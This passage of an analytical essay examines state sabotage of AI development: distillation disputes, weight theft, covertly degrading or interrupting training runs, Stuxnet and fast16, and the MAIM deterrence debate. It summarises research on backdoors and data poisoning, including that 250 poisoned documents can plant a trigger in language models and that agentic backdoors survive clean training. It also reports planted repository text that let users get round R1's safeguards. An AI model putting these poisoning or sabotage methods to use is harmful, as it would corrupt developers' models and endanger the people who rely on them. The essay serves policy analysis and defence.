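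A limit on outgoing data that made stealing weights very slow would hardly affect a campaign like this. If each answer had 500 words, at six bytes a word, three million answers a day would come to 9 gigabytes, an average of about 0.8 megabits a second. All 151 million answers would fill less than half a terabyte. They also look like ordinary customer traffic, because the developer meant to send each one to somebody.

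China's commerce ministry rejected the American advisory the next day. It called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique used throughout the industry, and said American developers had themselves disclosed using it on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* reports that the foreign ministry also called the claims unfounded.

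The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, and object to false identities, evasion of regional restrictions and breaches of contract. The commerce ministry defends the technique in general. Its complaint about double standards is partly fair if American companies copied Chinese models in the same way. But many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to use, and learning from a model with its owner's permission is different from doing so through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

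The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi does not clearly cover copying a model through its outputs, because a company that uses a false name to put questions to a publicly available model is not obviously stealing a trade secret.

### Whether copying gives a state a reason to spare the original

A company that learns from a rival's model needs that model to keep running. If the American agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, an attack that shut down the leading American developers would also damage China's AI industry. China's commerce ministry says that the country's progress comes from its own research and investment. If that is true, the same attack would harm Chinese developers much less, and China would have a weaker reason for restraint.

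Some Chinese companies may rely on American models in real time. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek routed live customer conversations through Claude and used the answers as training data, according to The Straits Times. If Claude stopped working, those customers might notice at once. Anthropic also says that hackers whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to Russia, used AI at nearly every stage of an espionage campaign against Ukraine. A state whose spies rely on a foreign AI service has a small reason not to attack it, although the spies could probably switch to another model.

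These examples concern the machines that answer customers. If an attack destroyed only a training cluster, Chinese developers could still copy the victim's current model. They could also copy the next models of other American developers, since the agencies say the Chinese companies distil from several. Losing one American training cluster would be a minor problem for a Chinese company that copies from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

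The size of the loss also depends on what the Chinese government wants. Suppose copying keeps Chinese models six months behind American ones, and an attack halts American progress for a year. Chinese developers could spend the first six months catching up by copying what the Americans had already achieved, but would then have to rely on their own research. At the end of the year, Chinese models would be worse than if the Americans had continued, but they would no longer be behind American ones. A government that mainly wants good models for its economy would count that year as a loss, while one that fears American dominance might count it as a success, even if its companies had only copied.

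The earlier doubt about whether military planners consider companies' losses applies here too, especially if the government merely knows about the distillation. Planners would have a clearer reason to protect the American models if copying them were an official programme.

Stealing the weights could have the opposite effect. An intruder who has copied the latest checkpoint no longer needs the victim to use that model. If the intruder then deletes the victim's checkpoints, the intruder's government might for a time have the only working copy of the best model in the world. It would lose the chance to steal the next model, which would matter a great deal in a long rivalry, but a government that thinks the current model will be decisive would care very little about that. A developer that discovers a theft of weights should therefore check quickly whether the intruder can also destroy the developer's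 own copies.

American efforts to prevent distillation would weaken whatever restraint distillation produces, because China would lose less by disabling Claude or GPT if its companies could no longer learn from them. This is a poor reason to let the copying continue, since the restraint is uncertain and the copying harms the developers. Tighter export controls have a similar side effect, because they reduce China's interest in keeping TSMC running.

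One of the recommended defences also comes close to sabotage. The agencies advise developers who suspect malicious distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the copier gets less out of them. Help Net Security describes mild forms of this, such as inconsistencies of style, and says that developers can alter responses to confirmed offenders without telling them. A developer that went further and gave a copier deliberately flawed answers would secretly damage a rival's next model through its training data. The copier would have obtained those answers by breaking the developer's rules, but Beijing might see little difference between this and an American attack on a Chinese training run.

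## Sabotage of training: stopping a run or spoiling it unnoticed

A developer can spoil a copier's next model by giving it flawed answers to train on, without touching the copier's machines. A saboteur who gets into a rival's training cluster, or tampers with the data and software it uses, has more options. They could interrupt the training run, which delays the model, or degrade it, so that training finishes on schedule but the model performs worse than expected. They could also plant hidden behaviour, so that the model works well until a trigger makes it act in the attacker's interest.

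| | Delay | Visibility | Risk of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the run | Hours if the equipment survives, months if something hard to replace does not | Obvious at once, though it may look like an ordinary breakdown | High for a missile or mass deletion, lower for one broken part |
| Degrading the run | Grows until somebody notices | Low for a small loss of quality; ordinary tests reveal a large one | Low while the developer blames its own mistakes |
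| Planting hidden behaviour | None during training; possibly a recall and retraining later | Very low until the trigger appears | Low at first, but the behaviour may show who benefits |

Planting hidden behaviour in a rival's model is of little use to a state that only wants to slow the rival down, because the harm comes once the model is finished and widely used. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives poisoning an American coding model so that it writes subtly insecure software for American customers. In their scenario, the poisoning does not delay training, and the developer discovers it nine months after the model's release. Banks and government agencies can then no longer trust any of the code the model wrote for them.

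A state's own companies may also depend on the target, and the three kinds of sabotage would affect them differently. Stopping a run at a dedicated American cluster would do Chinese companies little harm. Degrading the model would harm them more if they distil it, because they would be copying a worse model. A hidden trigger would probably not affect them, since someone who copies a model by asking it questions is unlikely to type the trigger by chance. A state whose companies copy a rival's models therefore has some reason to prefer planting a trigger to degrading the model.

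### How long each kind of damage lasts

Suppose a run needs 90 days, the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, a restart takes two hours, and a replacement power component takes six months to arrive.

| What happens | Work lost | Wait before resuming | Run finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run crashes on day 60 | Up to 1 hour | 2 hours | Day 90, about 3 hours late |
| Corruption begins on day 20; the developer finds it on day 60 | 40 days | 2 hours | Day 130 |
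| Corruption begins on day 20; the developer finds it on day 90 | 70 days | 2 hours | Day 160 |
| An attack destroys a vital power component on day 60 | Up to 1 hour | 6 months | About day 270 |

Hourly checkpoints protect well against a crash but do not help with corruption, because the developer keeps saving corrupted copies. The figure of 40 days also assumes that the developer still has the checkpoint from day 20 and knows that the corruption began then. If it keeps only the last 30 days of checkpoints, all of them are corrupted, and it has to restart from the beginning and finishes on day 150. Keeping one checkpoint a day for the whole run would avoid this. At 10 terabytes each, the checkpoints would take up 900 terabytes, and that much storage is cheap compared with a cluster.

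The developer might lose the same 40 days to a spy who never changed anything. If it discovers on day 60 that an intruder has been able to alter files since day 20, it has to decide whether it still trusts the model. A cautious developer might go back to day 20 even if it finds no changes.

### Stuxnet and fast16

The best evidence that states carry out slow, concealed sabotage comes from nuclear programmes. Stuxnet increased the pressure inside Iranian centrifuges and disrupted their spinning while it showed the operators normal readings. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* attributes the program to the United States and Israel and reports that a Dutch agent secretly installed it in the autumn of 2007. Its makers wanted the damage to build up gradually, so that engineers could not find the cause and Iran would lose time while other governments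 tried to bring it back to negotiations. Investigators did not find it for three years, until after it had spread to computers elsewhere and made them crash.

A program called fast16 is a closer precedent for AI, because it spoiled calculations instead of machinery. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), a report by the security firm's research group SentinelLABS, describes software with timestamps from 2005 that altered certain engineering programs to produce wrong results. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on one of them would have got the same wrong answer.

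*Fast16*, a paper by Symantec, another security firm, identified the target more precisely. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and it reduced the calculated pressure once the simulated material passed a density that uranium can exceed only inside an exploding nuclear weapon. Weapons designers would probably have concluded that a design had failed when it might have worked.

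Both firms examined the code, so its existence and purpose are well established. It is less certain who used it and against whom. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the target was Iran but told Zero Day that he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The suspicion that the United States, Israel or another ally wrote the code is based largely on a leaked NSA file, which contained instructions for the agency's hackers to carry on if they came across fast16.

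SentinelOne says that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, apparently counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Zero Day reports that Stuxnet's makers were already registering internet addresses for it in November 2005, so the two programs probably date from about the same time. The Chinese security firm Antiy has also studied the samples. In the title of its response, *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, it questions SentinelOne's motive for publishing, but that motive has no bearing on whether the code is real.

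Nobody has shown how much time fast16's victims lost. Symantec thinks an expert could have noticed inconsistencies in the results, and it found a hint that someone did. The attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after supporting a newer one. They may have done this because the engineers had come to distrust their results and gone back to the older version.

If that is what happened, the sabotage depended on continuing espionage. A state that wanted to degrade AI training would face a worse version of this problem, because AI developers constantly change their software. The state would have to keep its access for weeks or months without being noticed.

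SentinelOne notes that checking a calculation on a separate system would defeat this kind of attack. An AI developer could repeat a few hours of training on a cluster that different people maintain. But large training runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice, so the comparison would reveal big errors more reliably than small ones.

### An insider at ByteDance

The best-known accusation of sabotaging AI training concerns an insider rather than a state. ByteDance accused a doctoral intern of tampering with the code of an internal training project in June and July 2024. The company said he was unhappy with how it had allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). It dismissed him in August and sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million).

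ByteDance called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and more than 8,000 chips "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). It said the tampering had disrupted a research project but no official projects. The intern did not immediately reply to Reuters, so this is only the company's side of a lawsuit.

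If ByteDance's account is broadly right, one dissatisfied junior employee interfered with a large developer's training for weeks. An intelligence agency could recruit someone in the same position and give them better advice on avoiding notice. The account does not show that such a person could seriously delay a frontier model, since the company says its main work continued.

### What experiments have found

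Tampered training software can also make a model slightly worse. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine combinations of image-recognition models and data sets. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, with an average loss of 1.4. Losses this small look like normal variation between training runs unless somebody trains a clean copy for comparison.

The models in these tests were tiny by frontier standards. Rahaman and colleagues say that larger models within one family resisted the attack better, but their figures support this for only one of the three image collections. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the attack would affect a frontier model.

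A saboteur also has to judge how much damage to do. A loss of one point might not matter to the rivalry, while a loss of ten would make the developer investigate. Frontier developers predict a large run's results from smaller ones, so they would notice an unexpected shortfall. But they would probably look first for a mistake of their own, and new models sometimes disappoint for innocent reasons.

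More research has gone into hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Adding clean text did not dilute the effect of the poison, contrary to what many researchers had expected.

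The same pattern appears in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, in which the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

The models poisoned with 250 documents behaved normally without the trigger, so the finding does not show that so few documents could make a rival's model worse in general. Help Net Security nonetheless cites it when describing contamination of a rival's training data as a low-cost method of sabotage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is much simpler than behaviours such as secretly sending out data, and that frontier models are far larger than any in the experiments. Souly and colleagues also found that further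 training on clean text gradually weakened a similar hidden behaviour.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous case, in which AI agents run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training text for models of up to four billion parameters, and the hidden behaviour survived later training on clean data. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the largest model showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was only 10.5%. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning.

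That attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, more than 200 times the 420,000 or so in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It still had some effect when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to about 500,000 tokens. They found that larger models were more vulnerable, whereas Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, while Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more.

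An outsider also has to get the poison into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that someone would need to comment on between 100,000 and one million web pages to place 250 documents, and calls this feasible with automated commenting. Banerjee and Aarne describe a smaller, real case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards.

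Poisoning the public web is one form of sabotage that shared dependence might discourage. Chinese and American developers collect many of the same pages, so Chinese operatives who poisoned them could also poison Chinese models. Beijing could warn its own companies what to filter out, but each warning would make a leak more likely. An insider who poisoned one developer's private data would avoid this risk to Chinese models. Banerjee and Aarne think developers may check such data less carefully than text from the web.

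### Access to the electricity supply

A saboteur could stop a training run by cutting power to the cluster, without attacking the developer's own systems. China allegedly used the hacking group Volt Typhoon to pre-position itself in infrastructure networks, including those of energy companies, though Beijing denies this. The accusation concerns infrastructure in general, not AI, but training clusters depend on that infrastructure too.

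A blackout that damages nothing would delay training by up to an hour of lost work, plus the length of the blackout and the time needed to restart. On-site batteries, generators or a power plant could reduce the delay. To stop training for months, an attacker would have to damage equipment that is slow to replace. The attacker would also risk cutting power to homes and hospitals, which would probably provoke a much stronger response than a failure inside one company's building.

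A saboteur interested only in AI might therefore prefer a site's own power and cooling controls. Help Net Security says that attacks on these leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike. Access to the wider grid would be more useful in a war over Taiwan, when China might want to disrupt American ports, bases and communications at once. Any interrupted training would be a bonus. China may be saving the alleged access for such a war, so its restraint to date is weak evidence that it wants to spare AI developers.

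### Gladstone's $20,000 attack

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of operation for six months to a year. TIME magazine reported the claim after seeing a redacted version.

The length of the outage is the most believable part. Many data-centre components are back-ordered for several years, according to TIME, and China makes most of the world's supply of some of them. A site that lost an essential component and had no spare might easily wait six months for a replacement. If $2 billion of equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for six to twelve months wastes $200 million to $400 million, at least 10,000 times the price of the attack.

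The price is much harder to judge because the method is redacted. It may cover only the tools, not the work of learning how the site operates, getting access and avoiding capture. TIME gives no estimate of the chance of success. A site with spare equipment or several buildings might lose only part of its capacity. Many frontier sites also cost far more than $2 billion.

Harris and Harris spent a year on the research and visited a data centre with former American special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. This gives their findings some practical basis, though one visit can't show how vulnerable other sites are. Gladstone advises the US government on AI and security, so it benefits if officials consider the problem urgent.

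People interviewed by Harris and Harris described an attack on a particular component of a leading American company's AI data centre. The attack failed, but if it had succeeded it could have shut the site down for months. TIME names neither the company nor a suspected attacker. If the story is true, someone has already attempted roughly what Harris and Harris warn about.

A price of $20,000 matters less to governments than to terrorists and criminals, who have less money and may have less to lose. The United States or China could afford an attack that cost $20 million if it expected to delay a rival by a year. Both would care more about whether the attack would work and whether they would be blamed.

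### Why silence is weak evidence

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run. The failed attack that Harris and Harris heard about may have been a state's attempt to do so, but nobody has publicly said who was behind it.

The history of fast16 shows that this silence is weak evidence about covert sabotage. Somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, in 2017. A SentinelOne researcher noticed it in 2019, but the firm did not work out what the code did until 2026, about 21 years after its makers compiled it. Even then, only one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged the main file as malicious. Zero Day says it is unclear whether the victims ever found the code. A developer whose model performs poorly may have even less reason to suspect sabotage.

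News of sabotage may be more likely to leak from an AI developer than from Iran's weapons programme, but only once someone has discovered the sabotage. Iran's weapons designers worked in secret, whereas AI developers employ thousands of people who change jobs, talk to journalists and compare notes with friends at other companies. Rumours about the ByteDance intern were public within two months of his dismissal, but ByteDance had already identified a culprit by then.

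A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against open attacks than against covert ones, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a state has wrecked a frontier cluster and a 20% chance that a state has secretly degraded a training run. If the public would hear about nine in ten wrecked clusters but only one in ten degraded runs, no reports of either should lower the chance of a wrecked cluster to about 2%, but the chance of a degraded run only to about 18%.

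If developers compared their unexplained failures, a lack of reported sabotage could be better evidence that none had happened. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to set up a centre where frontier developers and national security agencies can share information about threats. Two companies that had each blamed a poor training run on bad luck might then discover that the same thing had gone wrong in both.

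## The threat of preventive sabotage as a deterrent

Entanglement suggests that rival states will mostly leave each other's AI training alone, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival lasting dominance. They expect leaders who foresee this to hesitate to start such a project. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

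### From spying to missiles

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that alone possessed it might quickly invent weapons its rivals could not resist, including ways to disable their nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, and they would also be in danger if its makers lost control of it. They would learn of the project because states already spy on each other, and they could stop it because it would need enormous data centres and chips from a fragile supply chain. A government that expected its rivals to detect and stop its project would gain little from racing ahead.

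The rival would respond in stages, starting with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, it would openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. It might then bomb the data centre and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each stage gives the other government a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will drift into this stand-off whether or not anyone plans it, and they suggest ways to make it less dangerous. They recommend that governments tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals inspect those data centres, perhaps with the help of AI. They also advise against fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a bid for dominance.

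MAIM is only loosely comparable to MAD, because it threatens an attack before the danger has fully arrived rather than retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike official policy.

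### Whether a lead would be decisive

The first country to build superintelligence might not dominate the others. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI may continue to advance without anyone getting far ahead. When they wrote, they thought China was only about six months behind the United States. A rival could also keep up by stealing the leader's model. Nuclear weapons could still deter an attack if their owners protected them well enough. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that an attack on a nuclear arsenal could easily miss dozens of warheads.

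Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant discovery takes time to test and manufacture. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. But they count preventive war among the dangers of a race, because a state might attack if it merely believed losing would mean domination.

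Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become a large one if AI took over AI research. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. If a decade of research took a year, a country six months behind would be five years behind at today's pace. This answers the point about China's small gap only if automated research is that fast, and experiments would still take time and chips, however clever the researcher.

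Deterrence depends more on what China's leaders believe than on who is right. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a decisive disadvantage, and that they care as much about applying AI as about having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Both accounts come from outsiders, and neither shows what Chinese military planners think. If they are accurate, though, China currently has little reason to threaten preventive sabotage, which would explain the lack of known attacks even if entanglement played no part.

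### Seeing the danger in time

A state that plans to stop a rival at the last moment has to know when that moment has come. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it probably would not know. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much and don't show up in satellite images. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, which had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress could also come in bursts, at many companies and sites at once, and a state that feared sabotage might spread false information to seem further behind.

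Arnold worries about two errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. A government that considers a missed bid for dominance fatal will tolerate many mistaken attacks, especially if real bids are rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies recognise 90% of the real bids but also raise false alarms over 10% of the harmless projects. For every 100 projects, they would raise about 14 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be false. If a government attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects, even though its agencies had judged 90% of all projects correctly.

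Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. They are right that fear and ignorance would exist anyway. But under a policy of preventive sabotage, a mistaken intelligence report can lead to an attack, and developers have another reason to hide their work.

It is also unclear how a state would obtain the inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give the state leverage to demand them. David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. He argues that a government can't credibly threaten to attack a dangerous project it can't identify, and that it needs the inspections to identify one. The only alternative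 he sees is to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but the other side would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

Inspectors would also need something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will be able to do. Counting a site's chips is easier, but the count wouldn't show whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

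### When a delay is enough

Even a well-informed attacker might only slow its rival down. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to many operators, and an operator who noticed an attack could turn off the power before it spread. Abecassis also draws on role-playing exercises about an AI race, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had yet to see an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development altogether. These exercises are only weak evidence of what would happen, because they reflect what the players expect.

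The further behind an attacker is, the longer the delay it needs to cause. If China were six months behind and delayed the United States by eight months, it could catch up, provided that its own work continued and the United States did not retaliate in kind. Russia is so far behind that an eight-month delay would achieve very little, and it would have to keep attacking for years. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

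Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had raised a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They argued that a state loses its project whether it gives it up to avoid sabotage or the sabotage succeeds, so it might as well carry on and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would apply only to the most dangerous kinds of development, so it can still push a state towards less alarming methods.

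Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that gets it first, the project costs 20, and sabotage would stop it 70% of the time. Racing is then worth 10 on average (0.3 × 100 − 20). If the state's only alternative is to give up AI, which is worth 0, it should race, as the RAND objection implies. But if it could keep developing ordinary commercial AI without interference, worth 15, it should accept the limit. The threat therefore works much better if it leaves the rival free to develop commercial AI. It would work less well against a state that valued getting superintelligence first at 1,000, because racing would then be worth 280 on average.

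The RAND researchers also doubt that either country could carry out the threat, because the other has hundreds of AI-related targets that only nuclear weapons could destroy. That may overstate the difficulty, because an attacker could stop one training run by disabling one cluster, though the run could resume once the developer found another.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or other attacks. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Delaney published this estimate alone, and his earlier article with Wildeford does not include one.

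Because Delaney's second step requires China to attack, the 25% estimate is the chance that an attack succeeds and the United States then gives way, not the chance that threats alone will keep the peace. The same figures imply a 42% chance of an attack that delays American AI, and about a 17% chance of such an attack after which the United States refuses to back down. They leave out the best outcome for MAIM's supporters, in which the United States slows down because of the threat and nobody attacks. The figures are one researcher's judgments, and if the probability of each step were ten points lower, the result would be 15%.

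### The red line and automated research

Hendrycks and colleagues think the project most likely to provoke sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. Hendrycks, who has given the example of thousands of systems doing this, expects such a project to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

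Abecassis thinks this red line is much too late. If the recursion went faster than expected, the rival would have almost no time to respond. It would also be hard to tell when the line had been crossed, because each new model speeds up AI research a little more. A developer could approach full automation in steps, none of which seemed to justify a war. MIRI's essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. But this would forbid much useful AI as well as the dangerous kind, and judging by the numbers above, a state is less likely to accept a limit that leaves it with little.

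Reports from 2026 suggest that the trigger is nearer than when Hendrycks and his co-authors described it. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

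Independent evidence suggests more limited automation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Writing code and running experiments may be much closer to full automation than deciding which results to believe.

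None of this is fully autonomous research, so on a strict reading nobody has crossed the line. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A rival waiting for a clear signal could hardly expect a clearer one, yet no known sabotage followed. China may have set its line further on, or may not have set one.

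The situation can also change quickly. A foreign intelligence agency that reviewed Anthropic once a year could have missed the entire rise from under 1% to 26%. It would know about the rise mainly because Anthropic published it, and a company that feared sabotage would probably stop publishing such figures.

Automated research could also be less conspicuous than a large training run. In the earlier example, one copy of a trillion-parameter model needed two servers with eight chips each. Five thousand copies would need 80,000 chips, with about a twentieth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or fewer chips if several automated researchers shared a copy. A developer could spread them over many ordinary data centres. The experiments would need more chips, and training the next model might still need a huge cluster that a saboteur could attack, but much of the research would be finished by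 then.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can work without being precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney use a similar American policy from 2018 to argue against MAIM, because it might deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. If a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it may well protect a training cluster too. The example therefore supports deterrence in general but weakens the case for MAIM.

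If verbal warnings fail, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early acts of sabotage to show the rival that it has gone too far. This can work if the attack is open, but not if the victim mistakes secret sabotage for a bug, as the engineers targeted by fast16 may have done. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can delay a project even if the victim never learns who did it, but a warning works only if the victim understands it. To send one, a state would have to give up some of the secrecy that makes the lower stages of the ladder comparatively safe.

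### Credible attackers and reluctant ones

Entanglement deters a state from attacking if the attack would hurt the state itself too badly. MAIM works only if the state would attack despite that harm and its rival knows this, so entanglement can undermine MAIM. If China depended so heavily on American clouds and chips that it would never risk damaging them, the United States could ignore its threats and race ahead.

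Both can be true at different times. In the earlier formula, a destructive attack with a benefit of 100 left a heavily dependent state 3 worse off. If the rival's project became so threatening that stopping it was worth 200, and nothing else changed, the same attack would bring a net gain of 47. The state would switch from restraint to sabotage once the benefit passed 106. It could therefore remain dependent on its rival and still make a believable threat to sabotage the most dangerous projects.

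However, a government close to a decisive lead would have more to lose from sabotage and might retaliate more harshly. If the harm from retaliation rose from 60 to 200 while the chance of blame stayed at 30%, the attacker's gain would fall from 47 to 5. Fear of war could therefore restrain the attacker even after entanglement no longer did.

Two governments may agree that sabotage is unthinkable in ordinary times and likely when a country nears a decisive lead, but disagree about which situation they are in. This makes the transition between the two the most dangerous period. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, asks whether the greatest risk lies in the uncertain period before human-level AI or in the race itself. The argument above suggests it is the uncertain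 period, when an official could sincerely mistake a rival's commercial project for a bid for dominance.

The states with the least to lose through shared dependence, such as Russia, can make the most believable threats. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot hope to compete. A stand-off between Washington and Beijing could therefore break down because of a third country that neither can speak for.

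### Security that stops thieves but leaves the threat

Developers are under justified pressure to protect their models better. But if a developer kept out every foreign spy, rivals could no longer check on its progress or secretly interfere with it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a stable threat of sabotage would require security strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for other governments to get in.

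Such a middle ground might exist under RAND's security levels, because level 4 should stop criminals and routine state operations but not a major state's top-priority ones. Delaney advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race not to pursue level 5. He reasons that China is less likely to use missiles if it can spy on American projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks.

It would be hard to keep a developer's security weak enough for a rival state to sabotage its work but strong enough to prevent theft. A developer that left itself open to China would also be open to Russia, and an intruder who could read its research records might copy the model weights during the same intrusion. The weakness also would not last, because each act of sabotage shows the victim what to repair, and the saboteur may eventually run out of methods.

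Theft may make sabotage less likely, because a state that can keep up with a rival by stealing its model weights has less reason to destroy its training clusters. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article describes stealing weights as a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between rivals without breaking anything. If perfect security made theft impossible, a state that had relied on it might turn to sabotage, especially if that state had enough chips to run a stolen model but could not train its own.

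Part of the conflict between preventing theft and leaving projects open to sabotage disappears if developers protect some things more than others. Limits on outgoing data hinder thieves but not saboteurs. A developer could also keep its weights on an isolated network in a building vulnerable to missile attack, which would stop most thefts while leaving a rival able to halt the training. The rival still couldn't see what the training was for, however, so it might attack by mistake.

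Agreed inspections could restore some of that visibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. A similar agreement for AI might ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Governments could also dismantle some of their data centres, so that a country that broke the agreement would take longer to get ahead and its rivals would have more time to notice.

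RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to hide, disperse and harden it so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. This approach, known as deterrence by denial, has the advantage that nobody needs to judge a rival's intentions correctly before acting.

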